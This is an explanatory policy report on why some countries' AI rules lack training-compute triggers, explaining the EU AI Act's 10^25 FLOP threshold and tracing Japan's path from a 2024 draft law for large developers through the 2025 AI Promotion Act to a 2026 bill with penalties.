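# Why Japan, Singapore and India have no training-compute triggers in their AI rules

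## What a compute trigger is and what it means to do without one

A compute trigger is a legal rule that takes effect when the computation used to train an AI model passes a set amount. Past that point, the developer has certain legal duties or the model is presumed to be risky. The best-known example is in the European Union's 2024 AI Act, which sets the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic operations. Japan, Singapore and India have no such threshold in their national AI rules or guidance, which include Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, Singapore's governance frameworks and the AI Governance Guidelines that India published in November 2025.

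There are four possible explanations. Triggers might harm innovation. The three countries might have no developers big enough for a trigger to cover. Their governments might prefer to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. Or officials might doubt that computation measures danger at all. Judging these explanations requires some knowledge of how a trigger works and how it helps a regulator.

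### Counting the operations

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that make it up, as a computer processes data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. A threshold in FLOP therefore applies to the total computation used to train a model, regardless of how fast the chips were.

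For a language model there is a simple estimate, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) recommend for large dense models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. "Dense" means that every parameter is used for every token. Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the formula overestimates their compute if P is the full count.

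Take a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (100 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP

That is just over the European line. With 16 trillion tokens the same model would come to 9.6 × 10^24 and stay under it.

A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's sample calculation assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 24 days to train the example model. The Commission accepts either method, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. For the example model, that margin runs from about 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a company this close to the threshold could honestly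 report a figure on either side of it.

Sources disagree about which operations count toward the total. The AI Act adds together the main training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of artificial training data that are not publicly accessible, even if the developer discarded them. It excludes safety testing and failed experiments that taught the engineers something but did not become part of the model. Heim and Koessler would count only the main run. They argue that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden with little benefit.

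### From the number to the duties

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models. This category is close to what others call foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. The lower tier covers all general-purpose models and requires their providers to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Compute matters even in this tier, because the Commission treats training compute of 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model belongs in the category.

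The 10^25 FLOP threshold belongs to the Act's upper tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". The Act ties this risk to high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Models with these capabilities are commonly called frontier models. Nobody can determine a model's capabilities from a design document, so the Act relies on training compute. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, a model with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute is presumed to have high-impact capabilities until its provider shows otherwise.

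If the company behind the example model wants to sell it in Europe, it should estimate the compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks, so the notice can arrive months before the model is finished. The notice contains the estimate and explains how the company reached it. If the estimate is below the threshold, the company must still monitor its compute use during and after training in case the total passes the threshold later.

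The company may submit a rebuttal of the presumption with its notice, and it bears the burden of proof. Its most promising argument is that the model falls short of the frontier, which the Commission expects it to support with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which helps a company at 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. Safeguards do not support a rebuttal, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to have systemic risk even if it is well protected. It counts the protections towards meeting the company's duties instead. Those duties still apply while the Commission reviews the rebuttal. If it accepts the argument, they end on the day it informs the company, though the company must notify again if the facts change substantially.

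If the company files no rebuttal, or its rebuttal fails, it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against intrusion.

The Commission also has discretion to designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. Designation is an official decision that a particular model or company is subject to special duties. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include compute, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

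These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

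The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026, though the Commission can change it without new legislation, through a delegated act. When the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explained the threshold, a handful of companies made models with systemic risk. Bertuzzi, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026), expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and noted that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

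The United States had a lighter version for a time. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. They had to report how they protected the model's parameters from theft and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists it as revoked and the European rule as in force. Other jurisdictions with compute triggers at the end of 2026 include California and South Korea, both at 10^26 operations.

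### Why a regulator would want one

The strongest argument for a compute trigger is timing. A regulator who wants to hear about a powerful model before its public release needs a measure that is available by then, and few are. Capability tests need a trained model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Companies have commercial reasons to know the compute figure earlier, because they reserve chips and money for large training runs in advance. The AI Act's preamble gives this advance planning as the reason for early notification.

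Training compute is also easy to calculate from two numbers in the design or from a log of chip use. In explaining its lower threshold of 10^23, the European Commission stresses that training compute combines the size of the model and the amount of data into one figure that providers can estimate without much trouble. It calls compute an imperfect proxy but adopts it as the most suitable approach at present. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud company renting out the chips can also confirm how much computation a customer used, without seeing the customer's data or the design of the model.

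The third advantage is that a high threshold spares small developers almost automatically, because compute costs money. This matters most for countries that worry about their start-ups. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures assume a chip rental price that they describe as optimistic, and they leave out staff and all the experiments before the final run. A university group or a young company adapting someone else's model will rarely spend that much. The protection weakens as chips get cheaper, unless the threshold rises too.

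Even defenders of triggers such as Heim and Koessler concede that compute, which is easy to measure, is a crude proxy for risk, which is hard to measure. They want the threshold to work as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, with safeguards chosen based on the results. They compare it to the EU's Digital Services Act, which singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union for special risk assessments, although a user count doesn't measure harm either. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the European Commission's research service, recommends using the filter to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

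### Doing without

A country without a compute trigger may still have many laws that apply to AI. Heim and Koessler themselves hold that most AI rules should not depend on compute. A hiring tool can discriminate whether its underlying model is large or small, and a small model can infringe copyright as well as a large one. But the country has no fixed point at which a developer must, without being asked, tell the state about a powerful model and examine it for dangers.

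Governments can fill some of that gap by other means. One is sectoral rules, which the regulator of a particular field, such as finance, health or telecoms, makes and enforces. For example, a bank supervisor's requirements for automated lending decisions apply to a bank's system however much compute went into it. Another is soft law, which covers guidelines, codes and frameworks that carry no legal penalty. A soft-law document could name a compute threshold above which extra care is advisable, but that would not be a trigger, because crossing it would create no legal duty. Many governments have also set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and advise ministers, usually without enforcement powers. Such an institute may get access to a frontier model before release if the developer agrees.

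A promotion-first approach is one whose main stated purpose is more AI development and use, with risk control built around that purpose. The term describes a government's aim but not the policy tools it uses, so it does little to explain why a trigger is missing. A government could put promotion first and still ask its two or three largest developers for a notification. The EU's AI Act has a trigger, even though its aims also include promoting innovation and uptake.

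The absence of a number therefore needs explaining country by country, and it can come about in three ways. In the first, a government, or politicians close to it, proposes a trigger and then drops it. This leaves the best evidence, because the draft can be compared with the final text and there is often a record of who objected. But a draft that would regulate "large" developers without settling on a measure of size does not yet propose a compute trigger, and dropping it shows little about what officials thought of compute.

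Officials may instead have argued against triggers even though nobody in government had proposed one. The evidence for this is a reason given in a consultation reply, speech or policy paper, and its value depends on who gave it and exactly what they rejected. An objection to licensing AI models, or to the European approach as a whole, is broader and may have nothing to do with compute thresholds.

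The remaining possibility is that official papers never mention the idea. Their silence is equally consistent with a deliberate decision that nobody wrote down and with a drafting committee that never considered the question. Commentators often suggest a motive afterwards, but even a plausible one is their inference and not the government's reason. The evidence on Japan, Singapore and India has to be classified this way one document at a time, because the same country can drop a proposal one year and not mention the subject the next.

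## Japan's 2024 proposal to regulate large model developers, and why it was dropped

In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor proposed that Japan put the developers of the most powerful AI models under legal supervision. They were volunteers working with an AI project team in the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and they called their draft the Basic Law for the Promotion of Responsible AI. A year later the government instead submitted a different bill, which had no penalties and did not single out large developers. The 2024 draft contained no compute threshold, but the law would have needed some measure of size, and compute was an obvious candidate.

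### The draft law

*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* ("Draft on Legal Governance for Promoting Responsible AI"), a 2024 slide deck by Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, argued that the EU, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding rules, while Japan still relied mainly on soft law. It described two ways this could hurt Japan by leaving its government poorly informed. A company from a country outside the international agreements on AI might offer a powerful model to Japanese users without the government knowing anything about its training data or security. Or an American model might cause harm, and its developer would deal first with the American and European authorities, which had legal powers over it, so Japan would learn less, and later.

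The draft law would have let the government designate developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". The draft did not specify the scale. It left open which indicator to use and gave three examples: the number of parameters, the training data, and whether the model is general-purpose. Training compute is not among them, although for a dense model it depends on the first two. The draft also left open whether developers would have to notify the government before being designated, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Small models and start-ups were not the target, according to *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024), an English summary by Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute, a law firm's research arm.

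A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- test the safety of its AI in especially risky areas, with its own staff and with outsiders
- share information about risks with other companies and the government
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished model parameters
- have third parties find and report vulnerabilities
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI
- publish what its AI can and cannot do
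- promote research on the risks AI poses to society

Tonomura and colleagues took these duties from the voluntary commitments that 15 AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. They left out only the eighth commitment, to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. The proposal would therefore have legally bound the biggest American developers to duties they had already accepted in principle. Companies or industry bodies would have written the detailed standards, an arrangement known as co-regulation.

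Each designated developer would have had to report regularly on its compliance, either to the government or to a body such as Japan's new AI safety institute. The government would have published its assessment and could have demanded corrections. After a breach or an incident, it could have inspected the company's premises. Developers who broke the reporting duty or disobeyed an order would have faced surcharges or criminal penalties. The draft did not specify the amounts or which breaches would be crimes.

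### From the party to the government

The draft was a private proposal, but it had backing in the party. Reuters, in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, described a plan to ask the government for a law that year, with penalties for developers such as OpenAI. In April the project team published the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024) ("AI White Paper 2024"), which drew on the draft. It called for a minimal legal framework covering models with extremely large risks, but did not specify how to identify them. It also made voluntary guidelines the basis of Japanese AI governance and set the goal of becoming the world's most "AI-friendly" country.

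In May 2024, the Japanese government's AI Strategy Team distinguished high-impact developers from low-impact ones in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* ("On Approaches to an AI System of Rules"). Officials wanted no regulation for the low-impact group, which includes many start-ups and researchers. For the high-impact group, they asked whether Japan needed to supplement its guidelines with a law imposing duties on internal safeguards and disclosure.

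The officials cited the European and American compute thresholds in footnotes, along with an unofficial estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4. But they warned that risk was hard to define by a number because a model's size might not stay proportional to its performance. They suggested considering size together with use. Official doubt about size as a criterion therefore goes back at least to May 2024, when a law for large developers was still under discussion.

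In August the government opened a study group on AI legislation (AI制度研究会) under its AI Strategy Council, a panel of outside experts. Jiji Press, in *AI法規制で初会合 岸田首相「世界リードする議論を」* (2024), described the group's subject as the legal regulation of generative AI developers. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told the first meeting that it should also discuss whether Japan needed legislation at all. He asked for rules that combined safety with innovation, could adapt to fast change and followed international guidelines. He also wanted the government to buy and use AI properly.

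Keiji Tonomura and Naoto Ikegai, who helped write the draft, joined the study group, and their co-author Atsushi Okada sat on the council above it. In August and September the group heard from 15 experts and organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, the Japanese developer Preferred Networks and the city of Kobe. It next met on 26 December, when officials presented a draft interim report without a designation scheme or penalties.

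The study group's minutes (2024), which do not name speakers, record one direct argument against penalties. A member said that a first law with penalties would trap everyone in the details of the duties, and that it was better to begin with something flexible and think about the next stage once the system was running. Another member called the draft report the best possible starting point for legislation.

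### The study group's reasons

The AI Strategy Council and study group published the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025) ("Interim Report"), on 4 February 2025. It starts from the premise that existing law already deals with many harms from AI. A long table matches risks with statutes, such as product liability and road vehicle law for a malfunctioning self-driving car, copyright law for imitated artwork, and the Criminal Code for fraud and defamation. The group cited real cases, including one in which someone used generative AI to write a computer virus.

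Some of the laws in the table match their risks only loosely. For suicides that follow long conversations with an AI system, the table lists the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention, which the group added after a member of the public suggested it. The only risk with no law listed is that people lose control of AI with human-level general abilities. The group left the use of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to the ministries responsible for security. These dangers are among those the American reporting rule was meant to address, so by setting them aside, the group removed much of the case for a special rule on frontier developers from its agenda.

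The study group accepted that penalties give binding rules force, but thought such rules could hold back the field they covered and that precise legal duties take time to write. Guidelines are quick to change but depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The group also thought Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new rule could make them hesitate more than necessary over research and new services.

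From this, the report drew the general rule that the government should respect companies' autonomy and legislate only where voluntary effort cannot be expected to deal with the problem. It should rely on existing laws first. Any new regulation should protect only the rights that need it, set clear boundaries and impose a burden that start-ups can manage. The report gives no test for deciding when voluntary effort is no longer enough, although two industry bodies had asked for more detail on this.

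The group discussed size as a trigger in only one sentence. It noted that other countries regulate AI according to its scale, such as training compute, or its number of users, but said Japan needed to examine which factors to consider because developers had built high-performing models that did not depend on scale. The group thus questioned compute thresholds without rejecting them, and left the decision for later.

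The report did recommend legislation. It wanted a central body with legal authority, a national plan, and guidelines based on the Hiroshima AI Process, the initiative through which the G7 countries agreed a voluntary code for AI developers in 2023. It also wanted a legal basis for asking companies, foreign ones included, to cooperate with government inquiries. For a large developer, the difference from the party draft is considerable:

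| | Draft law, February 2024 | Interim report, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Designated developers of models of a certain scale and purpose | Developers, providers and business users generally |
| Safety testing | Legal duty in especially risky areas | Voluntary, with government guidelines |
| Information for the state | Regular compliance reports and possible inspections | Cooperation with surveys and incident inquiries |
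| Response to problems | Correction orders, surcharges, criminal penalties | Guidance and advice, plus existing law |

The original concern about information thus survived in a weaker form. The study group wanted the government to gather information on the safety of models that many people use every day. The government would therefore choose models by how widely they were used, regardless of their training compute.

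### Weighing the explanations

The government did not publish a reason for setting the party's draft aside. The study group's list of earlier work includes the officials' May 2024 paper but not the draft law, and the group wrote that Japan had not been considering AI-specific legislation. Any explanation therefore has to rely on the group's reasons for its own approach and the order of events.

Japan was already moving away from the proposal before American policy changed. President Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the final report, but the December draft of the *中間とりまとめ* had already taken the same direction. The draft also contained the sentence doubting compute, which a trade body quoted in the consultation that followed. According to the minutes of the joint meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), officials said they had updated the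 text to reflect the new American order, among other things, without changing its substance. A member who spoke for business said that risk still needed to be handled properly, whatever was happening in the United States.

Trump's election in November 2024 could still have influenced the December draft. *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* (Habuka 2025) treats the report as a significant change of course from early 2024, when major new rules seemed imminent in developed economies. That contrast fits the dates but doesn't show that Japanese officials changed their minds because of Washington. Habuka also took part in the debate. The LDP's list of hearings shows that he spoke for an industry group, the AI Governance Association, five days after the drafters presented their proposal.

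Industry pressure is harder to judge. The public consultation ran from 27 December to 23 January, so the comments came too late to influence the December draft. The official summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), lists 340 comments from 38 organisations and 4,217 from individuals. Companies generally asked for light reporting burdens and clear definitions. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business lobby, opposed penalties because they might discourage research. The AI Governance Association shared the doubts about size and warned that size-based rules could miss risky cases.

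Others in the industry were less hostile to compute as a criterion. JEITA, the electronics industry association, wanted Japan to consider training compute and similar measures in step with other countries before deciding which AI to regulate. Meta complained that the report was unclear about which factors would decide whether a model was covered, and asked the government to justify any criterion that other countries did not use. Large developers could argue their case at the earlier hearings, before the December draft, but the list of speakers alone is not enough to show that the developers changed the draft.

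The volume of comments favored regulation, but officials decided against it. Individuals commonly asked for rules with penalties because they thought existing law and guidelines were inadequate. But their main concerns were copyright, deepfakes and false information, so their comments did not amount to popular demand for a law on frontier developers.

The survey figures in the interim report show a similar gap between public demand and official policy. In a KPMG survey of 17 countries, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13% thought current rules made it safe to use, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Government figures also showed low use of generative AI. In Japan, 9.1% of individuals used it, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China, and 46.8% of companies used it at work, compared with about 85% in the United States.

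The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, opens its case for legislation by stating that Japan is behind in developing and using AI. It puts Japan's private AI investment in 2023 at about $0.7 billion, twelfth in the world, compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. But low adoption doesn't by itself favour light rules. People who distrust a technology may use it more once someone supervises it, an argument the AI Strategy Team had recorded in May 2024. The figures support a law without penalties only if companies' fear of regulation holds back AI more than users' distrust does. The study group assumed this about Japanese companies but offered no measurement of it. JEITA disputed the premise, pointing out that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan.

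Compatibility with international codes does not explain the choice either. The Hiroshima code lets each country enforce it by law or through voluntary action, as the LDP had acknowledged in its white paper. The party's draft was also compatible with the code. Compatibility with the EU would, if anything, have favoured a compute measure, and JEITA made a similar argument.

The best-supported explanation, given in the study group's own papers, is that its members feared binding duties would discourage companies and preferred a flexible first law that the government could tighten later. The drafters do not seem to have fought this. Tonomura, Ikegai and Okada were all present when the chair, Yutaka Matsuo, asked the joint meeting of 4 February to approve the report, and nobody objected. Masaaki Taira, who had led the LDP project team, attended as digital minister and said that Japan's aim of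 being the most AI-friendly country would not change. Their presence makes it less likely that outside opponents simply defeated them, though it doesn't prove that they had given up on binding duties.

At the same meeting, the science and technology minister, Minoru Kiuchi, promised to aim for a bill in that session of parliament. The bill followed later that month. According to the AI Strategy Council's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025), he told the council in June that the government had based the bill on the interim report. The report had also recommended that the government keep reviewing the rules for future risks once these first measures were in place.

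## How Japan's AI Promotion Act works without a threshold

On 28 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act, which grew out of the interim report. The Act came partly into force on 4 June and fully on 1 September, according to the OECD's policy database.

Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the government's English version of the Act, has 28 articles in eight pages. Most of the articles are instructions to the government. None sets a compute threshold, requires a licence, creates a register of developers or imposes a fine.

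### Who the Act covers

Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence-related technology" as both the technology needed to replace human cognition, inference and judgement by artificial means and the technology of information systems that use it to process an input and produce an output. This definition covers spam filters as well as frontier models, and no later article narrows it by size, generality or method of training. The Act can use such a broad definition because it requires so little of companies. If it imposed heavy duties, the definition would burden almost every software company.

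Under the basic principles in Article 3, Japan should keep the ability to research and develop AI at home, make its AI industry more competitive, and treat the technology as important for national security. Only the fourth paragraph deals with harm. It states that AI used for wrong purposes or in inappropriate ways could help criminals, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and it calls for transparency and other necessary measures. It does not specify who must be transparent to whom, and it has no separate rule for the most capable models.

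Articles 4 to 8 assign responsibilities. Research institutes (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) should "endeavor" to cooperate with government measures. Businesses "must cooperate" under Article 7, which covers anyone who develops or provides AI products or services and anyone who uses AI in business. The same article encourages them to use AI actively and create new industries. The duty to cooperate is the strongest one the Act places on a company, but what it requires depends on the measures the government adopts.

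The Act mentions large-scale computing once, in Article 12, which requires the government to expand shared computing facilities and data sets for researchers and businesses.

### What the government can do

Under its Article 16 investigation power, the government collects information on AI trends in Japan and abroad, and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate use or development of AI has infringed people's rights and interests. It considers how to respond, and on that basis gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes "other necessary measures". Article 13 also requires the government to issue guidelines that follow international norms.

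Articles 19 to 28 set up an AI Strategy Headquarters in the Cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, with the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy as deputies and all other ministers as members. It drafts the AI Basic Plan, a national programme that the Cabinet must approve and publish under Article 18, and coordinates policy across ministries. Article 25 lets it request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can also ask anyone else, including a private company, to cooperate if it finds this "particularly necessary".

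Early press coverage made these powers sound stronger than they are. The Peninsula's *Japan's Cabinet approves AI bill to balance risk management, R&D* (2025) reported that the government would investigate businesses that infringed people's rights and tell them to take corrective measures. The Act does provide for investigations, but it gives officials no power to order a correction, enter a company's premises or demand a document under threat of punishment. To get a company to correct something, they can only give it guidance or advice.

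The Act also has no clause on publicly naming companies. The nearest basis would be the end of Article 16, which covers providing information and taking other necessary measures. A government could argue that this lets it publish the result of an investigation, including the company's name. But the article sets no conditions for publication and gives the company no right to reply first, which suggests that the drafters did not design it as a sanction. A minister's promise to name uncooperative companies would be a statement of policy and would not add to the government's powers under the Act.

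The Act still puts some pressure on companies. A company that ignores an inquiry fails to meet a statutory duty, even though nobody can fine it, and the study group had thought Japanese companies unusually anxious to comply with rules. Article 4 commits the government to using AI itself, which gives companies that hope to sell to it a commercial reason to stay on good terms. Article 2 of the supplementary provisions requires the government to review the law and change it if necessary, so companies that refuse to cooperate with the voluntary system give officials a reason to replace it.

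### A very large model and a serious harm

Suppose a company with no office in Japan trains a language model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, thirty times the European threshold, and sells access to Japanese customers through its website. It has no obligations to the Japanese government before the release, so it need not report the training run, test the model or appoint a local representative. If it also sells the model in the EU, it should have notified the European Commission early on, but Japanese officials may first learn of the model from the news.

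A few weeks later, criminals use the model to break into a Japanese hospital group's computers. The hospitals cancel operations, and patients' records appear online.

The Act doesn't say whether it covers foreign companies such as the developer, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, reports that parliamentary discussions made clear that it should. The developer counts as a business under Article 7 because it provides an AI service. The case also fits Article 16, even if the developer is not at fault, because someone used AI for a wrongful purpose and harmed people's rights.

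Officials can now ask the company what its safety tests found, whether it saw the misuse and what it has changed since. The AI Strategy Headquarters can make its own request under Article 25, and can ask the health ministry and local governments what they know about the attack. After the analysis, the government can advise the developer to block certain requests or watch suspicious accounts more closely, and can warn other hospitals.

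If the developer cooperates, this could work well. If it doesn't answer, officials can ask again, seek help from a foreign regulator that has stronger powers, or publish a general warning. The police and the data protection authority can act where their own statutes apply. But nobody can use the AI Promotion Act to force the developer to hand over its test results or withdraw the model.

The position is weaker still if the hospital stops the attack in time, even though a near miss may be the only warning a government gets about the most dangerous models. Article 16 provides for analysing cases in which an infringement has occurred, so it is unclear how far officials could press a company over a near miss. Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) ("AI Law Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders with Penalties for High-Performance AI") reports that a member of a government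 working group raised this problem in October 2026.

### Guidelines, reports and tests

Japan has three voluntary substitutes for a compute trigger. The AI Guidelines for Business set out how developers should behave, reports under the Hiroshima AI Process give information about them, and Japan's AI safety institute can examine their models.

The internal affairs and economy ministries introduced the Guidelines in 2024, before the Act existed. The Guidelines are for developers, providers and users of AI, and carry no penalties. In them, the ministries ask for additional care from organisations that deal with "advanced AI systems". The Hiroshima Process uses the same term to mean the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. This is close to what the EU means by high-impact capabilities, but the EU also sets a training-compute threshold that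 settles most cases in advance. Without one, a Japanese developer has to judge for itself whether its model is among the most advanced.

The ministries again defined categories without referring to model size when they drafted new ones in February 2026. The Japan News' *AI Agents Should Consult Humans, Say New Rules from Japanese Govt* (2026) describes a draft revision covering "AI agents", which understand their environment and act on their own, and "physical AI", which takes in information through sensors and acts through a machine such as a robot or a self-driving car. One of the draft's examples is that a business should get a customer's consent before an AI system sells them something expensive. A system using a small model could easily make such a sale without consent.

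The Hiroshima Process provides some of the information that a notification would. Participating developers answer a common questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. But a company with something to hide can decline to take part, and participants can describe their risk management in general terms without disclosing to a government that a new model is coming.

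The Japan AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, evaluates the safety of models. The Act does not mention it. The institute needs the developer's consent to test a model before release or to test it without the safeguards that ordinary users face.

Officials have also built more soft law on the Act. By November 2025 they had released an outline of the Article 13 guidelines for comment, as a submission by the Japan Association of New Economy shows. In August 2026 a government panel broadly approved a code on intellectual property for generative AI companies. Jiji Press reports that companies accepting the code would announce this on their websites, notify the government, and then either follow each provision or explain why they don't. The provisions include wide disclosure of what data companies trained on and how they collected it, and the code also covers foreign companies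 serving Japan. This "comply or explain" method gives the public more information than a guideline alone, although companies can still decline to accept the code.

### The Basic Plan and its early revision

The government adopted its first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. The Cabinet Office's draft outline had kept the aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country and grouped the measures under four headings: faster adoption of AI, stronger domestic development, leadership in AI governance, and continuing change towards an AI society. The Japan Association of New Economy complained that the outline lacked a sense of crisis. It wanted the government to admit that Japan had lost the competition in cloud computing and would probably lose in AI too.

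The plan, as reproduced in an April 2026 Cabinet Office paper, combines AI promotion with risk control and treats AI strategy as central to national investment. Under the plan, Japan would raise the value of its workforce and industries at home and sell more AI abroad, partly to shrink the "digital deficit", the gap between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own.

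On 19 December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the AI Strategy Headquarters that AI was changing very fast and asked for a fuller, revised plan by the following summer, with investment targets, regulatory reforms, training and a data strategy. Working groups began meeting in February 2026, and one discussed how to strengthen the AI Safety Institute.

The revision took on a security purpose in June, when the government published a draft that warned of a growing danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Jiji Press reports that officials had in mind Claude Mythos, a frontier model from the American company Anthropic, and planned to work with foreign governments and AI developers. The same draft called AI that acts autonomously a direct source of national power, so the government still supported the technology despite the warning.

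CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, a trade-press article that relies on The Japan Times, adds that the government wanted to expand the institute's role and get early access to the newest models, so that it could prepare before they were widely used. A compute trigger would provide such early warning, but Japan was now relying on agreements that developers could refuse.

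### The turn towards binding duties

By the autumn of 2026 the government had begun to rewrite the Act. In May, a chapter of the governing LDP's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0") had already called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". A new working group on AI legislation first met on 28 October. Vice-minister Akihisa Shiozaki told members that a debate only about whether to tighten or loosen regulation could no longer deal with the problem.

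The group has seven members, and three of them, Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada and Naoto Ikegai, helped write the 2024 draft law for designated developers. The others include a representative of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and the head of the AI company ABEJA. Members thought that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some areas and not in others, and one suggested that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. Another noted that sectoral rules apply close to the point of use, so they don't cover the development and testing of models. Some members also warned that companies might hold back if they could not tell whether a law covered them, and that a law Japan could not enforce abroad would burden only Japanese firms.

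Officials showed the group the European and American compute thresholds. A member replied that the necessary compute would fall over time, so the law would also need categories based on measured capabilities. This argument was compatible with using a compute threshold as one test among several.

On 11 November officials proposed a way to narrow the law. Only specified risks from AI systems above a certain level of performance would need new binding rules, while existing laws and guidelines would handle everything else. The working group's outline of 18 November, which Nihon Jiji Shimbun also covered, listed the specified risks as the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour by AI that seriously disrupts society. The 2025 study group had left the weapons and cyber risks to the security ministries.

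The outline also contains the clearest evidence of how Article 16 has worked. The government had carried out inquiries under it, and some businesses had not cooperated, as in the hypothetical case. The outline does not identify the businesses or the inquiries, so readers cannot tell whether they involved frontier models or how much information officials failed to get. Officials cited the lack of cooperation as a reason to change the law, along with the duties in California and the EU and greater concern about misuse since the start of 2026.

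Companies disagreed about how far the new law should go. Anthropic told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported incident reports and half-yearly risk reports for developers of the most advanced models. It asked that reports under the Hiroshima Process count towards the Japanese reporting duty. Google opposed duties before release and wanted incident reporting limited to cases such as actual serious harm in Japan. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, asked for protection of trade secrets and for rules that were as effective against foreign providers as domestic ones.

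On 27 November a government panel presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The fullest description, Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), is second-hand and draws on Japanese and other press reports. It says the duties would apply to services that have high performance, for which training compute is a possible measure, and enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. The outline does not set a number for either condition.

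If the bill becomes law in this form, the developer in the hypothetical case would probably have to block requests that help with cyberattacks and report the hospital incident. The outline does not set a reporting deadline, but it mentions the 15 days usual in California and the 72 hours due to apply in New York and Illinois. If the developer's safeguards were inadequate, the government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the company ignored the recommendation without a valid reason. The company would face penalties only if it disobeyed the order or refused a demand for reports. The AI Safety Institute might carry out the technical investigation, but whether to allow on-site inspections is undecided.

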